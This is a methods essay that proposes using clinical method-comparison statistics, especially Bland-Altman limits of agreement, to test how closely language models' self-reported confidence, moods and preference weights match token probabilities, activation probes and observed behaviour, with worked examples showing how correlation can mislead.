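# Measuring agreement between AI self-reports and internal or behavioural measures with clinical method-comparison statistics

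## Self-reports as instruments, and how medicine compares two instruments

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a digit) that could come next. Researchers often ask models for self-reports, which here are numbers describing the model itself, such as how confident it is in an answer, how happy it is, or how much price counts when it recommends a flat. They can also measure the same things without asking. They compute internal measures from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to its answer, and estimate behavioural measures from what the model does, such as how often its answers are right.

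When language model studies have two measurements of each item, they usually compare them with a correlation. Correlation measures association, the tendency of two measures to rise and fall together, whatever their levels. When medical researchers compare a cheaper blood-pressure monitor or a gentler heart test with the existing one, they usually measure agreement, which is how close the two readings are on the same patients and in the same units.

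### Asking a model for a number

To elicit a self-report, researchers ask the model a question and give it a scale for the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models answer test questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 (no belief in it) to 10 (full confidence). They divided each rating by ten to put it on the same scale as a probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked for confidence in a separate follow-up, once as a decimal between 0 and 1 and once as a percentage. Moods have no standard scale, so researchers invent one. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, interrupted conversations with the request "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" and asked similar questions about interest, focus and impulsivity.

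The simplest way to take the reading is to let the model write its reply and pick out the number. Chatbots normally draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can bring a 7 one time and an 8 the next. A researcher can remove that scatter by always taking the most probable digit. A third option uses the whole distribution and computes the expected value over the digit tokens:

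r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 9·p(9)

Here p(i) is the probability of digit i as the first token of the reply, rescaled so that the probabilities of the ten digits sum to 1. In one example from Martorell and Bianchi, the written answer is 5 and the expected value is 5.29.

Martorell and Bianchi compared the three readings on 32,000 answers. The most probable digit clustered on a few values, while the expected value spread about as widely as the sampled digit. For happiness, the expected value also correlated more strongly than the sampled digit with an internal measure of the same concept (0.44 against 0.31), but for impulsivity the choice of reading made little difference. Stated confidence often clusters too. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated only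 eight distinct confidence values on one dataset, and that more than half of its statements were exactly 95%. Weighting the digits by their token probabilities fixed the clustering.

It seems best to treat the written digit and the expected value as two separate instruments. A person chatting with a model sees only the digit, so a study that finds close agreement for the expected value has tested a reading that person never sees. An instrument can also fail to give a reading. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, Mistral-7B-Instruct produced a usable confidence number for only 0.2% of the items in one dataset under one wording of the task.

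### The measures on the other side

For a multiple-choice question the usual internal measure is a token probability. The network gives each candidate answer letter a raw score, its logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(logit of a) / Σ exp(logit of b), where the sum runs over all the candidates b

The probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to the letter B, 0.10 to the other letters together, and the rest to words such as "The" that might open a sentence. The raw probability of B is 0.30, but its share among the valid letters is 0.75, and researchers use the same name for both. Longer answers can be scored in more ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists the probability of a single token, the likelihood of the whole sequence, a length-normalised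 likelihood, and inverse perplexity, which also adjusts for length. These can differ widely. For example, an answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence likelihood of about 0.12 and a per-token average of 0.9.

Free-form answers add another difficulty because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled five replies, grouped them by meaning and computed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the replies are spread across different meanings. Semantic entropy tracks uncertainty, but it isn't a probability and has no fixed place on a 0-to-1 scale.

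For moods and other states, researchers use probes. A probe is a direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes to predict the next token. To build one for wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi put 20 to 24 neutral questions to a model twice, once under instructions describing the high end of the concept and once under instructions describing the low end. They averaged the activations over each reply, subtracted the low average from the high one, and divided each coordinate by its variance so that a few highly variable coordinates would not dominate. They then scaled the result to length 1. A new text's score is how far its activations extend along this direction. The score has no natural unit, so a 3 on the probe can't be compared directly with a 3 on the 0–9 question. The score can also differ between the reply that came before the rating question and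 the point where the model answers it.

Behavioural measures need many observations. A single answer is right or wrong, so a rate of correct answers exists only for a group of questions, or for one question that the researcher asks repeatedly. Another approach has judges rate what a model writes and sets the ratings beside its questionnaire scores, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does with human raters and a panel of language models. Preferences call for choices. A researcher can offer a model hundreds of pairs of flats that differ in price, size and distance from work, record the picks, and fit an equation such as

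P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)))

where aₖ and bₖ are the two flats' values on attribute k and wₖ is the weight that best accounts for the choices. The self-report is then the model's own statement of its weights. The fitted weights carry sampling error, and their overall size depends on how consistently the model chooses, so a researcher has to rescale them before comparing them with anything the model states.

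### Two meters and seventeen people

Around 1978, a cardiologist brought the statistician Martin Bland a paper and said something was wrong with it, but he couldn't tell what. As Bland and Altman (2012) recall in *Agreed Statistics*, the paper compared two ways of measuring stroke volume (the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat), an established method using dye and a newer one using electrical impedance. The two methods' readings correlated across patients. The researchers had also taken several pairs of readings on each of 20 patients, and the correlation within a patient was significant for only one of the 20. The researchers concluded that the methods did not agree.

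Bland saw that this conclusion did not follow. If a patient's stroke volume holds steady, repeated readings vary only through measurement error, and there is no reason to expect the errors of two separate devices to correlate. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one significant result in 20, however well or badly the devices agree. His colleague Douglas Altman had met a related problem in a study of leg measurements, where two observers' readings correlated at 0.99 even for the least reliable measurement.

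Altman and Bland were not the first to object to using correlation to compare two methods. *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* credits Westgard and Hunt, who wrote in *Clinical Chemistry* in 1973 that correlation had "no practical use" for this purpose. The two statisticians added a simple replacement, which they presented at a conference in 1981 and published in a statistics journal as *Measurement in Medicine* (Altman and Bland, 1983). Researchers kept using correlation. According to *Comparing Methods of Clinical Measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1992), the 1983 paper was too mathematical for the people who needed it, and clinical colleagues urged the pair to write a plainer version with a worked example.

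That version, Bland and Altman (1986), *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, appeared in the *Lancet*. Its main example is peak expiratory flow, the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out, measured in litres per minute. Seventeen of Bland's colleagues and relatives blew twice into a standard Wright meter and twice into a smaller "mini" version. The paper compares the meters using the first reading from each, and these 17 pairs are a good introduction to the basic statistics.

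The mean is the sum of the readings divided by their number n:

x̄ = Σxᵢ / n

It comes to 450 for the large meter and 452 for the mini. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far readings typically lie from their mean:

SD(x) = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here it is 116 for the large meter and 113 for the mini, mostly because some people have much stronger lungs than others. The Pearson correlation, r, asks whether people who are above average on one meter are also above average on the other, and by proportionate amounts:

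r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / [(n − 1) · SD(x) · SD(y)]

It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when all the points lie on a straight line. The Spearman correlation, ρ, replaces each reading by its rank, from lowest to highest, and applies the same formula to the ranks. With no ties this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between a person's two ranks. It equals 1 whenever both meters put people in the same order, even if the relation between the readings is curved. For the peak-flow data r is 0.94 and ρ is 0.90.

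By the standards of the time 0.94 would have settled the matter in the mini meter's favour. Bland and Altman instead subtracted one reading from the other for each person. The differences had a mean of −2.1 l/min, so on average the meters hardly differed, but their standard deviation was 38.8. From these two figures came the limits of agreement, a band that should hold about 95% of the differences, and it ran from −79.7 to 75.5 l/min. A patient who moved from one meter to the other could see a change of nearly 80 l/min with no change in the lungs. The authors judged this unacceptable for clinical use. They suggested that a gap of 10 l/min would not affect a patient's treatment while one of 100 probably would, and they advised researchers to fix the tolerable gap before collecting data. (The sample was one of convenience, and they disclaimed any verdict on the actual meters.)

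The paper became one of the most cited in statistics, with more than 27,000 citations by Altman and Bland's later count. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2012) examined which methods researchers used in practice. The review searched five databases for comparisons of medical instruments published from 2007 to 2009 and found 210 studies that met its criteria. Of these, 178 (85%) used the Bland-Altman method, and 99 of those used it alone. A little over a quarter of the 210 studies used correlation, often alongside another method. Twenty studies used only methods that the reviewers considered inappropriate.

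The 85% covers only researchers who already knew they were asking about agreement and had two readings they could subtract, because the reviewers searched for the word "agreement" and excluded association studies and studies whose two outcomes had different units. The review also criticises a 2009 study whose situation is similar to that of language models. The study compared two questionnaires about hand and arm function, found a correlation of 0.91, and proposed one as a useful alternative to the other.

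### The self-report as the new device

The proposal is to apply this design to AI, with the self-report as the new device, the internal measure as the established one, and test questions or conversation turns as the patients. For each question, the researcher records the model's stated confidence and the token probability of the same answer, then subtracts one from the other. The researcher uses these differences to estimate how far apart the two measures are likely to be on a new question.

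The motive is also much the same as in the clinic. Only people with access to a model's internals can read its token probabilities and activations, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, users of many deployed systems have only the model's own statement. A program that discards answers below 80% confidence could use either the stated confidence or the token probability if the two stayed within, say, five percentage points of each other, but not if they differed by as much as forty, however strongly they were correlated.

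This method works even if the comparison measure is not the true value. Zhang and colleagues stress that token probabilities are imperfect guides to uncertainty. Likewise, neither meter in the 1986 paper gives an unequivocally correct value, so the analysis estimates only how well one could replace the other. The method is harder to use without shared units. In an example from Bland and Altman's 2012 history, a depression score of 21 means something quite different on the PHQ-9 questionnaire than on the Beck inventory. Stated confidence and token probability can at least both run from 0 to 1, but a happiness rating and a probe score cannot be subtracted until they are put on a common scale.

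Few researchers have taken this approach. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) correlated the two kinds of confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, reported the share of variance in stated confidence explained by the answer's token probabilities (about 10% at most), which is also a measure of association. The 25-model questionnaire study found a mean correlation of 0.09 between self-reports and rated behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi also measured association, with good reason, since probe scores and ratings share no unit. Habit may partly explain why the other studies did so. Bland and Altman attributed the popularity of correlation in medicine partly to imitation, and noted that referees sometimes complained when a paper left it out.

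Zhang and colleagues come closest to the clinical approach. They report association, closeness in value, and the match between confidence and accuracy as three separate results. (Machine-learning researchers call the last of these calibration, which in measurement science means fitting a function to convert one measure into the units of another.) The average correlation across their settings was only 0.135. They measure closeness by Euclidean distance, which squares the gaps and loses their direction, so it cannot distinguish a model that always overstates its confidence from one that errs both ways. Karmakar and Chatterjee do report the direction. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, the average stated confidence of five small models exceeded their average token probability by 25 to 60 percentage points. This is a bias in the clinical sense, but they don't report limits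 of agreement, which would show how much the gap varies from one question to the next.

Related work on language models already uses these clinical statistics. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) applies Bland-Altman analysis to pairs of graders. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compares 30 models' average scores in two groups of patients using the concordance correlation coefficient, which equals 1 only when every pair of values is identical. Neither study involves self-reports. Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no study that used a full Bland-Altman analysis or a concordance coefficient to compare self-reports with internal measures. The searches did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so they may have missed a study by a clinical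 group.

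## What a correlation hides about agreement

Two measures can correlate strongly and still differ by large amounts, as the peak-flow meters did. A correlation can also be weak when the differences are small. The size of r depends partly on which questions the researcher chose and on whether the calculation combined data from several models.

### Shifts and changes of scale

Suppose a model gives four answers token probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and states its confidence in them as 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Every stated confidence is 20 points above the token probability, yet r is exactly 1. It is also 1 if the model states 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, half the token probability each time. The formula for r uses each reading's distance from the average reading of the same method, so a constant added to all the readings cancels out. Halving the readings halves both the numerator and one of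 the standard deviations in the denominator, so this cancels too. The same holds for weaker correlations, so adding 20 points to every report would leave an r of 0.6 unchanged. But a program that keeps only answers with at least 80% stated confidence would then start keeping answers it used to reject at 60%.

Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, used simulated readings to show that a correlation does not detect a constant difference between two sets of measurements. They generated 100 true values and measured each one twice with random error, and the two sets of readings correlated at 0.86. When they added 2 units to every reading in one set, the correlation stayed at 0.86. They also describe two scanning methods for bone density in the arm whose readings correlated at 0.98, although one method tended to read 0.02 g/cm² higher. A correlation also misses errors of scale.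 Skinfold calipers pinch a double layer of fat, and Bland and Altman pointed out in 1986 that the caliper reading correlates perfectly with half the caliper reading. Sotgia, Mangoni and colleagues (2017), in *Strategies to enhance graphic and results interpretation of a regression-based approach*, combined the two errors in an invented laboratory method that doubles the reference value and then adds 10, and its correlation with the reference is also 1.

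The bias can also change direction along the scale without lowering the correlation. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, took two raters' measurements with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and modified the data so that one rater overestimated low values and underestimated high ones. The correlation was then 0.94. A model that avoids extreme numbers would produce the same pattern, for example by stating 60% where the token probability is 40% and 85% where it is 99%.

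A high r does not establish that the relation is a straight line. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 correlate with their squares at 0.97. Chemists often cite an r close to 1 as proof that an instrument responds in proportion to concentration. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry discourages this, according to *From a glimpse into the key aspects of calibration and correlation* (Stalikas and Sakkas, 2024).

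### How the choice of questions changes r

Imagine two measures with no bias at all. Each equals the same true quantity T plus its own random error e, and the errors are independent and equally large. The two measures then share only the variation in T, and the correlation to expect is

r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The difference between the two readings contains no T, only the two errors. If each error has an SD of 5 points, the differences have an SD of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, whatever questions the researcher picks.

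| SD of the true values | Expected r | 95% limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.14 | −13.9 to 13.9 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | −13.9 to 13.9 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | −13.9 to 13.9 |
| 20 points | 0.94 | −13.9 to 13.9 |

A researcher could therefore raise r from 0.50 to 0.94 by adding some very easy and very hard questions, with no change in the model or in how closely its reports match. (The concordance correlation coefficient also depends on the range.)

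The peak-flow data show the same effect. The two meters correlate at 0.94 overall, but at 0.88 among people below 500 l/min and 0.90 among those above. As Bland and Altman remarked, it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each half than they do overall. In the simulated data from their 2003 paper, the drop is steeper, from 0.86 to 0.60 and 0.62. They also note there that researchers often recruit unusually varied samples because they reasonably want to test a method over its full range. In one ultrasound study, the babies' birthweights had an SD of 1,050 g, against 560 g in an unselected British sample, which would have inflated any correlation.

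Ranking models or datasets by their correlations is risky. Zhang and colleagues ran a regression over 363 results to find out what predicts a match between stated confidence and token probability. Other things being equal, the correlation was higher where a model's stated confidence varied more (standardised coefficient 0.19). But the gap between stated confidence and token probability was also larger there, and this relation was much stronger (0.78). A reader who took higher correlations as a sign of closer agreement would often have picked the wrong settings.

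Stated confidence tends to have a narrow range. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of items. In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models read three handwritten exam answers, matched them to authors aged 17, 28 and 45, and rated their confidence. Each model's ratings had an SD between 5 and 13 points. DeepSeek V4 had the smallest SD, and Lee observed that its nearly constant number cannot correlate strongly with anything.

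When a narrow range of values produces a low correlation, the self-report may or may not be at fault. If all the questions are about equally hard, there is little variation to track, and a more varied set would raise r. But if the token probabilities run from 30% to 99% and the model still states 95% almost every time, the self-report is defective. Readers can distinguish these cases only if the study reports the SD of both measures.

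### Close readings with a weak correlation

Here are five invented answers, with a token probability and a stated confidence for each:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (%) | 88 | 90 | 92 | 89 | 91 |
| Stated confidence (%) | 90 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 90 |

The correlation is 0.19, which most readers would call negligible, yet the two values in each pair differ by no more than 2 points. Adding a sixth answer with a token probability of 40% and a stated confidence of 41% raises the correlation to 0.997, although the first five pairs are unchanged. The sixth answer largely determines the result because it is far from the others, an effect statisticians call leverage.

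Ramírez, Toro and colleagues (2026) found weak correlations of this kind in *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring*, which tested a cheap wristband against hospital equipment on healthy volunteers aged 19 to 28. For heart rate at rest, the two devices' readings correlated at 0.98 and the wristband's average error was 1.99%. For blood oxygen at rest, the average error was smaller, at 1.64%, but the correlation was only 0.35. After exercise, the correlation was 0.21 and the error 2.98%. The researchers attributed the weak correlations to the narrow range of blood oxygen levels. Nearly all healthy young people have a level close to 100%, and the hospital monitor's readings had an SD of 1.35 percentage points at rest and 0.88 after exercise.

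They are right about the correlation. If the wristband made the same errors on patients whose oxygen levels had an SD of 10 points, r would be about 0.97. But the agreement was not good either. The limits of agreement ran from −5.7 to 4.5 percentage points at rest and from −8.1 to 6.9 after exercise, and they concluded that the wristband was not yet suitable where the absolute value matters. The percentage errors look small mainly because every reading is near 100. A wristband that always displayed the group's average would have made smaller errors.

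The same is true of the five answers above, where a model that replied "90%" every time would have matched the token probabilities slightly better. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that two measures can be close because both barely vary, even though neither helps to tell one item from another. A simple check is to compute the limits of agreement again with every report replaced by the average report. If the limits hardly widen, the individual reports add little.

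### What a small p-value rules out

Studies usually report a p-value with r. The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if the two measures were unrelated, so a small one is evidence only that they are related. For the same r, the p-value shrinks as the sample grows. In large samples, an r of about 1.96/√n is enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, which is 0.20 for 100 items, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000.

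Two recent studies show how weak a significant correlation can be. In Lee's study, Claude Fable 5 was the only model whose confidence was significantly higher when it was right. The correlation was 0.12 (p = 0.032), so confidence accounted for about 1.4% of the variance in correctness. Even that p-value is somewhat too low, because the calculation treated the three linked answers from each session as independent, a limitation Lee acknowledges. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), models marked 153 assignments under various configurations and rated their confidence in each mark. The confidence of the Gemini and GPT models had small but significant correlations with the size of their marking errors, 0.049 and 0.113. Both were in the wrong direction, as higher confidence went with larger errors. The researchers judged the ratings uninformative and left them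 out of their analysis.

Bland and Altman called the significance test for correlation irrelevant to agreement, since it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were unrelated. This argument applies only partly to AI self-reports. Readings from two peak-flow meters are bound to be related, but a language model's report about itself might have no connection with its internal state, so ruling that out is a real, if modest, result.

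### Pooling models or tasks

Pooling groups can create a correlation that hardly exists within them. Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and token probability for each combination of task, model and prompt, then correlated the averages and found an r of 0.48, with a p-value of about 10⁻²². When they separated the models by type, r was 0.26 for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and −0.005 for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. The instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on both measures, so much of the pooled correlation came from the difference between the two groups. A user deciding whether to trust a single answer needs the correlation across individual questions, which averaged 0.135, as mentioned earlier.

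Pooling models can also reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose model A has token probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70% and states 80%, 90% and 100%, while model B has token probabilities of 80%, 90% and 100% and states 50%, 60% and 70%. Within each model r is 1, but across all six pairs it is −0.54. Lee's data show a milder version. In the basic version of the task, the six models' average confidence and accuracy correlate at about −0.5, because the two least accurate models were among the most confident. Within Claude Fable 5 the relation was slightly positive. The negative figure is very uncertain because it rests on only six models, but it clearly would not describe any single model's behaviour.

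Pooling can also make agreement statistics misleading. In the invented example, the pooled mean difference is zero, although both models are off by 30 points on every answer. Turns from the same conversation also form a group, so the analysis should separate variation within conversations from variation between them.

### Ranks and flexible curves

Some researchers prefer Spearman's correlation because stated confidence is unlikely to have a linear relationship with the internal measure, but it discards even more of the information that agreement depends on than Pearson's r does. If the token probabilities of four answers are 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%, and the model states 90%, 91%, 92% and 99%, then Spearman's ρ is 1, although the first report is 85 points too high. Pearson's r is 0.91, which is below 1 because the relationship is not linear.

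*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, used Spearman's correlation to test whether there is "substantial agreement" between stated and internal confidence. It found little or no correlation for the two models tested. This is good evidence that stated and internal confidence did not rank the translations in the same order, but it does not show how far apart the values were.

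Tied values are also a problem, because the shortcut formula for ρ assumes there are none, while models repeat the same few numbers over and over. If a model always states the same confidence, all its reports share the middle rank and the shortcut gives 0.5, whatever the (untied) token probabilities are. The full formula, with tied readings given their average rank, correctly returns no value when all the reports are the same.

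An isotonic fit is the step-shaped curve that comes closest to the data without ever falling. A program sorts the items by report and, wherever the measured value drops from one item to the next, replaces the neighbours with their average, repeating this until no drops remain. The curve can fit the data perfectly despite a constant shift, a change of scale or any bend that keeps the order, so the four answers above would get a perfect fit. It can also fit noise. With 20 pairs of unrelated, normally distributed readings, it accounts for about 14% of the variance on average, so a researcher should test the curve on items not used to fit it.

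### Where correlation is the better tool

Many uses of self-reports depend only on how the reports rank a model's answers. A company that sends the least confident tenth of answers to a human reviewer will pick the same ones if every report rises by 20 points, provided the scale has room for the increase. For such uses researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated confidence. Both are high, but they rest on only nine and eight wrong answers, respectively.

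Stated confidence can also improve voting. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from gpt-4.1-nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised this to 78.3%. The winner depends on more than the order of the weights, however. Halving all the weights leaves the winner unchanged, but adding a constant to them makes the votes more equal and can change it.

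Correlation is also useful for screening. Bland and Altman accept that it gives some evidence of whether two methods measure the same quantity. Shaffer, Meehan and Zerr (2020), in *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research*, recommend it for finding short heart recordings that might replace a longer one, but not for confirming that they can. Of the 28 studies they reviewed, eight relied mainly on correlations or on comparisons of group averages, and only three set an acceptable difference in advance and tested against it. A researcher with a dozen possible wordings for a confidence question could use correlation to drop those whose answers track the comparison measure poorly, and then examine the differences between answers and measure for the two or three that remain.

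Of the writers cited here, the sports scientist Will Hopkins argues most strongly for correlation. He made the case against limits of agreement at a conference where Altman was the other speaker. His script, Hopkins (2010), *A Socratic Dialogue on Comparison of Measures*, uses an example involving self-reports, in which athletes state how much they train and an observer keeps a record. He points out that limits of agreement are no use when the units differ, as they do for a happiness rating and a probe score. He also questions the use of knowing that two measures are interchangeable if nobody knows whether either is any good. He suggests favouring the measure with the highest average correlation with all the others when no trusted standard exists. This rule has a weakness when applied to language models, because several internal measures come from the same token probabilities and will correlate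 with one another for that reason alone.

Hopkins further objects that limits of agreement set an impossible standard. He supposes that a difference matters once it exceeds 0.2 of the SD between people, and that one of the two measures is free of error. For 95% of differences to stay within that margin, 1.96 times their SD must be no more than 0.2 of the SD between people, which gives

r = 1 / √(1 + (0.2/1.96)²) ≈ 0.995

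He considers this too strict, since a measure with a much lower correlation can still be useful. But the required correlation depends on his margin, and Bland and Altman would set the margin by its practical consequences. If token probabilities have an SD of 25 points and the user can tolerate a gap of 10, the margin is 0.4 SD and the required correlation falls to 0.98. That is still far above any correlation in the studies of stated confidence described so far, so his objection has some force. A self-report that doesn't agree closely enough with the internal measure to replace it can still be useful as a rough signal.

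### Noise puts a ceiling on r

A low correlation can also come from noise in the measures themselves. The reliability R of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between items. If the errors are independent, it equals the correlation between two readings of the same items by the same method. The correlation a researcher observes between measures X and Y is then

r(observed) = r(without noise) × √(R_X × R_Y)

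Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Two measures of the same quantity would correlate at only about 0.63 if their reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5. The range formula above is the special case in which both measures track the same quantity with equal reliability.

Self-reports contain noise of this kind. Meyer and colleagues asked models to rate the same fixed answers again with equivalent wordings, and the stated confidence moved by an average of 0.043 to 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a cut-off of 0.8, this reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. If the errors are roughly normal, those shifts imply an error SD of about 4 to 7 percentage points in a single report. For a model whose reports have an SD of 10 points, reliability would then be between about 0.85 and 0.45. Even a perfect relation with a noise-free internal measure would produce a correlation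 of at most 0.92 at the higher reliability and 0.67 at the lower.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_X × R_Y) reverses the formula and helps show whether noise could explain a weak result. The average correlation in Zhang and colleagues' study was 0.135. If the token probabilities contained no noise, noise would have to make up about 98% of the variance in stated confidence to shrink a perfect correlation to that level. The shifts on re-asking are far smaller, so most of the weakness probably has other causes, including the narrow range of the reports.

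The corrected figure describes reports without noise, such as an average over many askings, but a user who asks once gets a noisy report. Noise also limits agreement. Bland and Altman found that two readings from the same person on the same mini meter could differ by about 56 l/min, so even a perfect second instrument could not have matched its single readings closely.

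## Checking that the two measures share a quantity and a scale

Subtracting one reading from another makes sense only when both are in the same units. Before collecting data, a researcher can check whether the two readings need a conversion and where it would come from. A stated chance of success and a measured success rate need no conversion. Stated importance weights and weights fitted to choices need a rule that sets their overall size, which the researcher can choose in advance. No such rule exists for a happiness rating and a probe score. The researcher would have to fit a conversion to the paired readings, and doing so would remove the average difference they wanted to measure.

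### Comparisons that already share a unit

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a comparison of this kind. Before the model answers a question, the researcher asks for the probability q that it will answer correctly. The researcher then samples N answers to the same question and marks each one a = 1 if it is right and a = 0 if it is wrong. The difference is

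d = q − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

If the model states 90% and gets 14 of 20 attempts right, it has overstated its chances by 20 percentage points. The same design works for other behaviour. A researcher could ask a model what percentage of certain requests it would refuse, send it 200 of them and count the refusals.

The limits of agreement depend on the number of attempts per question. Suppose a model has exactly an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 80%. Its self-report is perfect, so any difference from the measured success rate is sampling error. With one attempt per question, every difference is either −20 or +80 points, and the limits of agreement are about ±78 points. They shrink to about ±18 with 20 attempts and about ±8 with 100.

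Two measures can also share a range without sharing a unit. Dividing a 0–9 happiness rating by nine gives a number between 0 and 1, but not a probability. Zhang and colleagues had a better case for dividing their confidence ratings by ten, since they defined both ends of the scale. Even so, a rating of 7 doesn't necessarily mean 70% confidence, and asking for a percentage avoids this problem.

### Two percentages with different meanings

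Suppose a researcher tells a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and asks which side will come up next. The best answer is "heads", so a model trained to give its best answer should put nearly all its probability on that word, even though the answer will be right only 70% of the time. If the model states 70% confidence, its confidence is correct but about 30 points below its token probability for "heads".

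*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes this argument in general terms. Confidence refers to the chance that an answer is correct, while a generation probability refers to what the model should output. Training a model to give its best guess concentrates the output on that guess, so generation probabilities should be systematically higher than the chance of being correct. Free-form answers have the opposite effect, because different wordings of the same answer share the probability. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The city is Paris" gives each wording about 33%, although it always gives the same answer.

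A study also has to specify which token probability it uses, since there are several ways to calculate one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) has separate terms for several of these probabilities, and another for a probability the model writes out in its text.

The text placed before an answer when reading its token probabilities can greatly change the measured agreement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* varied only this text across five models and four datasets, keeping every answer and stated confidence fixed. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The mean difference between stated confidence and token score therefore shifted by 0.58. The token score was a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, which is not the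 probability of any event when the answer has several tokens.

A programmer may still want limits of agreement between stated confidence and token probability, to find out whether one could replace the other at a fixed cut-off. But the mean difference is not evidence that the model misstates its confidence. Testing that requires the success rate over repeated attempts. To test whether a model can report its own output probabilities, a researcher should ask about those, for example by asking the model how often it would give this answer if it got the same question 100 times.

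### Importance weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two models on the choices of 100 fictional characters, each with five hidden weights between −100 and 100. They then fitted a logistic regression to 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model to state those weights on a scale from −100 to 100.

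The fitted weights don't come out on that scale, because their overall size depends on how consistently the model chooses. If a model always picks the option with the higher weighted total, larger weights always fit better, so another part of the procedure has to limit their size. Plunkett and colleagues used a prior that pulls each weight towards zero. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) penalised large weights and then rescaled all five together so that the largest, ignoring its sign, became 100.

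That last step gives a familiar scale, but it lets one attribute set the scale for the other four. If the regression overestimates the largest weight by a quarter, the other four shrink by a fifth, while the one with the error still comes out at 100. An alternative is to divide each weight by the sum of all five, ignoring signs, so that each becomes a share of the total. In this invented example, a model chooses between flats:

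| | Light | Size | Noise | Storage | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stated weight | 80 | 60 | −30 | 20 | 10 |
| Stated minus fitted, largest set to 100 | 0 | 25 | −7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Stated minus fitted, as shares of the total | −10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under one rule, the model reports light exactly and exaggerates size by 25 points. Under the other, it understates light by 10 points and reports noise and storage exactly. The data don't favour either rule, because the overall size of the weights is arbitrary. Shares seem the better default, since they depend on all five weights and are easy to interpret. Researchers should choose a rule in advance and apply it to both the stated and the fitted weights, so that the differences concern only relative importance. Atkinson and colleagues rescaled the fitted weights but only averaged the stated ones,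 which doesn't affect a correlation within one character but would distort a subtraction.

Neither rule moves the zero point. A weight of zero means that the attribute doesn't affect the choice, and a negative weight means that the model tends to choose options with less of it. Suppose the fitted weights for light, size and noise are 40, 20 and −10, and the model states 70, 50 and 20. The correlation is 1, but the stated weight for noise is positive even though the model tends to choose quieter options. Subtracting each set's average from its weights would hide this error.

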